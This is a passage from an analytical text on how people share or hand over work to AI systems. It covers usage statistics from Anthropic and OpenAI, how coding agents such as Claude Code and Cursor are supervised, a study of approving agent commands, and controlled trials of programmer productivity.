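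| Feedback loop | Repair a script while the user pastes in each new error message | Automation | Partitioning: the computer repairs, the person tests |
| Task iteration | Draft a marketing plan, then revise it as the user asks | Augmentation | Sharing |
| Learning | Explain how neural networks work | Augmentation | Often no joint task |
| Validation | Check a database query that the user wrote | Augmentation | Back-up if the computer corrects the query, otherwise advice |

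### How well the groups match trading and sharing

Automation corresponds only loosely to trading, and augmentation to sharing, partly because a chat looks different over a minute than over an hour. When a user asks for a marketing plan, the user and the computer take turns, each waiting while the other writes. If the task is to produce the next message, they are trading it. Over an hour, though, both shape the plan and neither hands it over, as with two radiologists who read the same scan. Task iteration is therefore best classified as sharing, although it lacks the continuous physical contact that Abbink and colleagues require.

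Learning fits the scheme worst. Someone who asks how neural networks work may be writing an essay or just curious, and either way the computer only explains. Counting these conversations as augmentation makes joint work look more common than it is.

The feedback loop category causes the opposite error. Most of these conversations were about debugging, and the user had to run the program because the computer couldn't. Anthropic counts this as automation, even though the person was doing a necessary, if dull, part of the job. An agent that can run the program itself doesn't need the person for that part.

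### The trend on Claude.ai

Handa and colleagues classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. The later reports give slightly lower figures for the same period, apparently because their totals include conversations that fit none of the patterns.

| Period | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 report | 56% | 41% | 27% |
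| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The August figures come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), the first edition in which automation exceeded augmentation. They suggested that this happened because better models needed fewer corrections, or because people had grown more confident about handing over whole tasks. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that augmentation again exceeded automation by November. They thought that new features such as file creation and memory of past chats might have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. According to Anthropic (2026), augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026.

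These changes are small enough that the measurement method matters. Anthropic has used newer Claude models to label newer conversations, and different models don't always choose the same label. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the previous edition's model, automation was 45% instead of 49%. That would cut the rise since January from eight points to four. The fall between August and November was also four points, and Anthropic changed the labelling model again between those months. The drop in directive conversations, from 39% to 32%, is harder to explain by a change of model. Appel and colleagues say that the effects of changing models tend to be modest.

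The overall share of automated chats can also change when the mix of uses changes, even if people delegate each kind of task as often as before. For example, if 60% of coding chats and 40% of all other chats are automated, a fall in coding from 40% to 30% of all chats lowers the automated share from 48% to 46%. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because of student holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

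Anthropic has partly checked whether a changing mix of tasks explains these shifts. It cannot be the whole explanation, because directive use rose across many occupations up to August and augmentation recovered across many of them in November. But a comparison within Claude.ai cannot account for people who leave it, and Anthropic reports that coding was moving from the chat website to more automated products. If the people who delegate most move to those products, the remaining chats will look more collaborative even while Claude's users as a whole delegate more.

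The same difficulty affects one of the Index's more surprising results. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier used more task iteration and fewer directive requests than newer users did. Anthropic had guessed that people would delegate more with experience. This could mean that people learn to get more out of Claude by working with it, but early users were probably different from the start, and those who found Claude unhelpful have left the sample.

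### Requests that software sends

Businesses often use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive a reply without a chat window. A firm might use it to sort incoming emails or write sales messages. Automation made up 77% of this use in August 2025 and about three-quarters in November, when 64% of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

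Part of that gap comes from how Anthropic stores the data. Each API record is one request and one reply, with nothing to link it to what came before. A chat of 13 rounds would show up as 13 records, many of which could look like one-off orders. A record also doesn't show what happens to the reply. Software that drafts an answer to a customer may send it directly or show it to a support worker who rewrites it. Under the 1978 wording, the first is trading and the second is sharing, but the two requests could be identical.

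Anthropic reported that automation in the API data "decreased sharply" in February 2026, while augmentation rose only slightly. If both descriptions are accurate, many more records must have fitted none of the five patterns, so the drop in automation doesn't by itself show that businesses had started to keep more of the work for themselves.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may explain the fall. By February it accounted for a large share of the API sample. It splits a programming job into many small requests, and a labelling model that sees one of these out of context could reasonably label it "None". The fall may therefore reflect how the records divide up the work more than any change in who does it.

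### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

In June 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat products. The chat group also included Cowork, which can carry out longer tasks by itself, so the difference between Claude Code and chat alone would probably be larger.

Blog posts and articles showed the clearest contrast. People made similar requests in both products, but the median conversation that produced a post in the chat group took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, which is sharing the task in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 terms. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt from a person, which is trading.

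Anthropic also had a model rate each conversation's *autonomy*, or how much it left to Claude's judgment, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). A task can be highly automated but involve little autonomy. For example, when someone asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, Claude does all the work, but the original text largely determines the result. Building a website involves far more autonomy because Claude must choose among many possible designs.

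Average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of this gap, or 0.25 points, to people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. The other third came from people using the two products to make different things. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and the gap for short programs was 0.53 points.

Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining why autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in the chat group. The model could have played a part, since people may delegate more to a model they trust, and Opus, Anthropic's more powerful type of model at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of the chat group's conversations. Among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet model, though, autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code.

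This is plausible because each product makes a different division of work easiest. A chat assistant shows a draft and then stops until the user replies, so the simplest next step is to comment on the draft. Claude Code can go through many steps before it needs another message. A user can still ask a chat assistant for a finished post, or revise one 13 times with Claude Code, but has to deliberately choose to work that way.

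However, people choose which product to use, and someone who wants to hand over a task has a reason to open Claude Code. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions and found that women used Claude Code less than men in similar occupations. The automated share of women's sessions was also 7.3 percentage points lower. Women made up only 12% of the sample, but the result suggests that some of the gap between products comes from who uses them. Researchers would have to assign people to products at random to separate this effect from that of the product itself. The count of prompts also leaves out other ways to stay involved in Claude Code, such as approving or interrupting its steps.

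The computer sometimes did more work without the person doing less. Anthropic sorted work chats in the chat group by the pay of the matching occupations. Chats in the best-paid third had 53% more turns than those in the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 34% more in each turn. People seem to stay closely involved in more valuable work, at least when they do it in a chat.

The survey also bears on Bainbridge's concern that people lose skills they stop using. Users who delegated more were about as likely as others to say they learned more with AI. This is weak reassurance because, as Anthropic acknowledges, people may not notice a skill fading until they need it.

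Anthropic had published no later edition of the Index by mid-November 2026.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages by what the user wants. *Asking* means seeking information or advice, *doing* means having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task, and *expressing* means sharing views or feelings without wanting either. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and labelled one message from each. About 49% of the messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among work-related messages, 56% were doing.

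Much of the doing is sharing, although the word suggests trading. Nearly three-quarters of the doing messages at work were about writing, and about two-thirds of all writing messages were requests for ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied. If that proportion also holds at work, such requests make up about 28% of all work messages (0.56 × 0.75 × 0.67). Many of these users had written the text themselves, so they shared the work of writing with ChatGPT even if they traded the final polish.

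Chatterji and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of Microsoft's Copilot by Tomlinson and colleagues that labels the user's goal separately from what the AI does. This distinction would help with Anthropic's learning pattern. For example, someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap wants to fix the tap, but the AI only explains how, and the person does the repair alone.

A share can be misleading when total use is growing fast. Work fell from 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 27% a year later, even though the number of work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day, because personal use grew even faster. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages kept falling until the end of 2025.

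OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Outside work, asking is the largest category. This figure compares two settings, so it cannot show the shift from asking to doing over time that the title suggests.

Independent evidence from four countries does not support a general move towards delegation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Between December 2022 and February 2026, the share of conversations that delegated a task did not grow, while the share classed as expressing rose from a few percent to about a fifth.

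They also compared the first and last three active months of 449 long-term users, which removes the effect of new people joining. Doing fell by 3 percentage points and asking by 10.6, while expressing rose by 13.7. But the participants came from a website for small paid online jobs, and many were students. Only about a fifth of their conversations were about work, so the study provides little evidence about offices. It also covers only ChatGPT, so it would miss anyone who had started delegating to a different product.

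### What the records leave out

Each company can count only its own users, and user groups differ between companies. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, and contrasted this with 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Both companies' 2025 studies of chat users excluded business accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, still leaves out organizations' accounts and the coding agent Codex, where people are most likely to hand over whole tasks. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

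Chat records also leave out what people do after the chat, so Handa and colleagues could not see whether people edited a reply, checked it or copied it unread. They point out that the true share of augmentation may be higher than 57%, because a person can make a directive request for an email and then spend ten minutes rewriting it. The true share could also be lower, because a person may spend 13 rounds on a blog post but leave all the facts to the computer.

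The headline shares also count each conversation once, however much work it involves. In the June 2026 data, conversations about building apps used more than three times as much text, including the model's internal reasoning, as the median conversation, and explanations used about a fifth as much. Building an app therefore involved at least 15 times as much processing as giving an explanation. People tended to leave the most to Claude's judgment for the kinds of output that used the most computing, so weighting conversations by computing would probably make delegation look considerably more common.

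The labels are uncertain too. Anthropic's researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and agreed that the model had chosen the best of the five patterns in 90.7% of them, but the sample contained only conversations on which users had sent feedback. The boundary between the patterns also seems to have moved. In 2025, refining the AI's draft counted as task iteration, a form of augmentation. In June 2026, one of Anthropic's examples of a feedback loop, a form of automation, was a request to edit an email and then make it more casual.

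Giving each conversation a single label also hides when it combines several patterns. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which studied students using ChatGPT, included a "mixed" label. It classified 49% of conversations as augmentation, 26% as automation, 18% as mixed and 7% as other. If every mixed conversation had to be labeled either augmentation or automation, automation's share could be anywhere from 26% to 44%.

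Outsiders can't easily settle such questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella object that the companies choose the categories and release only summary statistics, which nobody else can reanalyse. Their study avoids part of this problem because they have the conversation records, but they used OpenAI's model and categories for some of the labels to compare their results with the company's.

Interviews can reveal changes that chat records don't. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

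Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is supervisory control. A record of prompts and replies would not show how much of the output anyone had read.

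## Coding tools: from completing lines to taking whole tasks

Programmers were the first large group of workers to hand whole tasks to AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's API in early 2026. Programming also leaves fuller records than chat, because programmers normally save each change, test it and have a colleague check it before it goes into the product. Researchers can therefore see what happened to the work after the AI finished.

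### One bug and three tools

Suppose an online shop's staff can download orders as a text file with commas between the columns. A customer called "Lee, Sons & Co." breaks the file, because the comma in the name pushes everything after it into the wrong column. Fixing this takes a few lines of code to put quotation marks around each name, plus a test to check that the fix works.

With *line completion*, the programmer finds the faulty code and starts typing. After a few characters, the tool shows a guess at the rest of the line. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it.

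A programmer can start an agent with one sentence describing the bug, then watch on the screen as it searches the code, edits it, writes a test and runs it. If the agent starts deleting the commas from customers' names, the programmer can stop it and ask for quotation marks instead. Depending on the settings, the agent may also wait for permission before each step.

The programmer gives the same description to an agent that works alone, usually on a computer in the cloud, and turns to something else. The agent returns a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that somebody reviews before *merging* it (adding it to the product's code). A programmer who wanted the names to keep their commas now has to notice any mistake in the finished change.

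To sort these cases, we can treat writing the repair as the task and the minutes a person or machine spends writing it as the period.

| Arrangement | Who works on the repair | Who can hand it back | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line completion | Programmer and computer | No handover takes place | Sharing |
| Watched agent, and the programmer redirects it | Programmer chooses the method, computer writes | Either | Sharing, by partitioning |
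| Watched agent, and the programmer only approves | Computer | Either | Trading, with human back-up |
| Agent working alone | Computer | Usually the computer, when it finishes | Trading: the computer replaces the programmer |

Completion mostly relieves the programmer of typing, though it can extend what someone who barely knows the language can do. The watched agent appears twice because its classification depends on what the programmer does, just as a Nissan driver may or may not share the steering with the car. A programmer who approves every step without changing anything is at level 5 of the ten-level scale and has handed the writing over to the agent.

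Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had about four prompts from the person, and each prompt led to about ten actions by the agent.

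This looks like partitioning, with the person deciding what to do and the agent deciding how. The 70% shows who set the direction, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone was involved while the agent worked, because someone who describes a bug in detail and then leaves the room has also made most of the planning decisions.

### Cursor's users and Cursor's own programmers

Cursor is a code editor that offers all three tools. In *The third era of AI software development*, published in early 2026, its co-founder Michael Truell describes them as successive eras. In March 2025, Cursor had about 2.5 completion users for every agent user. By early 2026, it had two agent users for every completion user, and most of its customers never used completion. Agents working alone in the cloud created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its own code. Truell expected these agents to do the vast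 majority of development work within a year.

Cursor sells these agents, and its staff have reason to use them more than other programmers do. The ratios also count people, so someone who gave an agent one small job counts as much as someone who used agents all day. Still, the way Cursor counts can't easily explain a reversal this large in about a year.

Truell says agents moved to the cloud because a programmer can watch only a few at a time, and those agents compete for the same machine's resources. An agent with its own machine can work for hours and return videos and working previews, which are quicker to check than lists of changed lines. In mid-2026, 87% of Cursor's most engaged users had started one agent while another was running, compared with 25% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles of engagement.

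Handing over a task completely did not always work well, though. Cursor published figures on how its cloud agents' conversations ended in June 2026:

| Length of conversation | Opened a pull request | Share of those merged | Ended in a merged change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One turn | About a third | 67% | About 22% |
| 12 turns or more | More than four in five | 59% | More than 47% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Conversations to which the person returned repeatedly were more than twice as likely to produce an accepted change, even though reviewers accepted a slightly smaller share of their pull requests.

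These results don't quite establish that people should stay involved. Some one-turn conversations were probably questions that never called for a pull request. People also give up on hopeless attempts early, so the conversations that reach 12 turns are the ones somebody thought worth continuing. Twelve turns also take more attention than one, and a programmer who starts ten tasks with one prompt each may get more done than one who sees two through to completion. Cursor would have to vary the amount of follow-up at random to find out whether staying involved helps.

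Users can also change the arrangement partway through a task. InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* explains that a programmer can start a session on a laptop, send it to the cloud overnight and pull it back to edit by hand. In the terms of the 1978 scheme, the programmer first shares the job with the machine, then hands it over and later takes it back.

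### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how supervision changes with experience. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it is Anthropic's own product, unlike software that other companies build on the API. They timed each turn from when the agent started working until it stopped, whether it had finished, needed an answer or was interrupted. Claude models sorted the reasons for stopping because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

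People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take all its actions without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes at the start of October 2025, and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. That figure then fell slightly as the number of users doubled. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and infers that people were letting the agent do less than it could. A changing mix of users and tasks could also produce a smooth rise.

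The agent also handed control back by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops Anthropic analysed, the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

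Anthropic interprets the figures on approval and interruption as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong, much as Sheridan described supervisory control. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

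The figures fit that account but don't establish it. People supplied missing information or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The two trends are also averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so the people who stopped approving actions may not be the ones who interrupt.

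Bainbridge's objection to relying on human monitors also applies here. If people cannot keep watching a quiet display for much more than half an hour, they will stop paying attention before an agent finishes a 45-minute task. A coding agent's screen shows more activity than a control panel in a chemical plant, but programmers hand over tasks so that they can do other work. Interruptions happen only when somebody is watching, so a record of them omits the mistakes that were missed because nobody was.

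### Does approving each step work better?

If people stop watching an agent closely, the alternative is to make it ask before it acts. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people also stop paying attention to permission requests. People approved 97% of the agent's requests, but that alone is weak evidence of inattention because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the command in one request to a plainly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

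They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Claude Code now has an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943. With this check, one computer does the task and another is the back-up. The person goes back to approving actions only if the check blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, which is a critical-event rule of the kind Inagaki described.

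The testers had no stake in the code, so programmers working on a real product may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature it wanted people to use. But one would expect the same decline over a session in anyone who had clicked "yes" 50 times.

People paid much more attention to larger questions. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting, but only 3% of its requests to take a single step. The agent presents a plan only once, and the plan concerns something the programmer has a view on. How often an agent asks for approval, and about what, may therefore matter more than whether its work should need approval.

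The automatic check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in mid-August. The February figures date from when everybody began by approving each step, so the same study today would probably find much less difference between beginners and experienced users.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI estimates how often agents finish tasks from its research staff. It uses a model to judge whether each task succeeded, and groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

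Delegation can be worthwhile even if the agent fails more than half the time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result take 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the average time is 0.75 + 0.77 × 3, or about 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent. At 46%, it is about 2.4 hours. The break-even point is 25%. The 45 minutes is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that the researcher always recognizes a failure, but the example shows how a rise like OpenAI's could make delegation worthwhile within months.

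The agents' success rate also varied with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. Monitoring, which OpenAI's researchers seem to be handing over first, was one of the four human roles in the 1978 scheme and the one Bainbridge thought people did worst.

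Some of the remaining 54% are presumably failures, and others succeeded after a person stepped in. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Researchers also set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's statement that "humans are still central to AI development".

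These are a company's estimates of its own product, and the September figures exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear. The researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so if they have learned to pick ones that suit agents, the success rate would rise even if the agent stayed the same. They have probably also begun delegating more ambitious tasks, which would lower the rate.

### Do programmers work faster?

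The best-known controlled trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor with the Claude models of the time. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, as Fortune reports, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

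The plausible range for that slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the participants knew their own code unusually well. They expected to be 24% faster but were 19% slower, which shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to help, although the uncertainty range for each group includes no effect. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

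METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI saves the most time on jobs like these, so the true gain is probably larger than the trial found. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

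Handing whole tasks to an agent also makes time savings harder to measure. Programmers often do an unrelated job while the agent works alone, and then struggle to say how long the first one took. Suppose a repair takes 45 minutes by hand. An agent takes 40 minutes, and the programmer spends five minutes giving instructions beforehand and 15 minutes checking afterwards. The repair now takes an hour, but only 20 minutes of the programmer's attention. Timing the repair would show a slowdown of a third, while timing the programmer's work on it would show a saving of more than half. Line completion is shared work, so the two measures are nearly the same.

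METR has since tried other methods. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR was measuring a slowdown around March 2025, though in different people and with a different measure. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group.

METR (2026) used a model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code records from seven of those staff would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that people worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with it. METR treats this as a loose upper limit. One reason for caution is that people give an agent jobs they would never have spent hours on themselves, so not all of the estimated time was actually saved.

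The newest method gives everyone the same job, so participants can't hold tasks back. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked unaided, so the pilot measures how much AI help improved between the two models, but not how much faster people work with AI than alone.

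### Somebody has to review it

Writing code faster helps only if the rest of the work keeps up. The best evidence comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses records of some 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared companies that had adopted AI tools with companies that hadn't yet, and looked separately at *assistants*, which suggest code as the programmer types or chats, and *agents*, which complete longer tasks with some independence. Using an assistant is roughly what Sheridan and Verplank call sharing, and using an agent is roughly trading.

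| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished work | No significant change | No significant change |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant, but only the increase in saved changes was significant for assistants. Finished work means jobs that reached the live product and whole projects the team completed. For agents, the data rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, which is well short of the growth in code. Chen and Stratton checked whether the jobs had simply become bigger and found no sign of it.

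They found the missing work in code review, which took longer after companies adopted agents. Reviewers also wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Limited review time can cancel the whole gain from agents. In an example with invented numbers, a team writes 20 changes a week and has time to review 22. Agents raise the number written by 23%, to about 25. The reviewers can finish only 22, so output rises by 10% and three changes a week pile up. If each review also takes 10% longer, the reviewers can finish only 20 a week, the same number the team finished before it had agents.

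Companies did not adopt these tools at random, and early adopters may have differed in ways the comparison does not account for. The study also counts every programmer at a company that had adopted agents, including those who never used them, which dilutes the effect. And teams may get better at reviewing agents' work, or give some of the reviewing to other agents. Even so, the finding is a good reason to distrust productivity claims based only on pull requests. Anthropic, for instance, reports that business customers who turned on its automatic check produced about 25% more pull requests. Among Cursor's users, the median pull request more than doubled in size during 2026, so their reviewers may face bigger changes as well as more of them.

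Trading has moved the programmer's work as much as it has reduced it. With completion, a programmer checks each line within a second and already knows what it is for. After an agent has worked alone, the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose of the whole change, like a support worker who takes over a long chat from a bot. It helps greatly that people can run software to see whether it works. In the shop's case, a single test with the name "Lee, Sons & Co." would show whether the comma had survived, if somebody thought to test for it.

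### Which skills still matter

Supervising an agent takes knowledge, though not necessarily of programming. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model rated how well each person seemed to understand the task and judged whether the session had succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests. Novices succeeded by this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at an intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

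Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce can apparently direct an agent nearly as well as a programmer.

The ratings are somewhat circular, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the person corrected the agent or the agent corrected the person, so a session that goes well can make the person look more expert. The results are also compatible with the finding that novices at the software company's help desk gained most from suggestions. All of these sessions used AI, so novices may have succeeded least often and still gained the most compared with working alone.

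Anthropic did not test anyone without the agent, so its sessions also cannot show whether programmers forget how to write code, as pilots may forget parts of manual flying. Some users' comments hint at dependence. One of METR's participants compared going back to unaided work to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests reluctance more than inability. A Cursor user quoted by InfoQ complained that the screen for managing agents "makes you lose any connection to your code". Any such loss would matter most in review. An accountant can tell that a total is wrong without reading the code, but finding a security hole in a change that passes all its tests still takes somebody who can read it.
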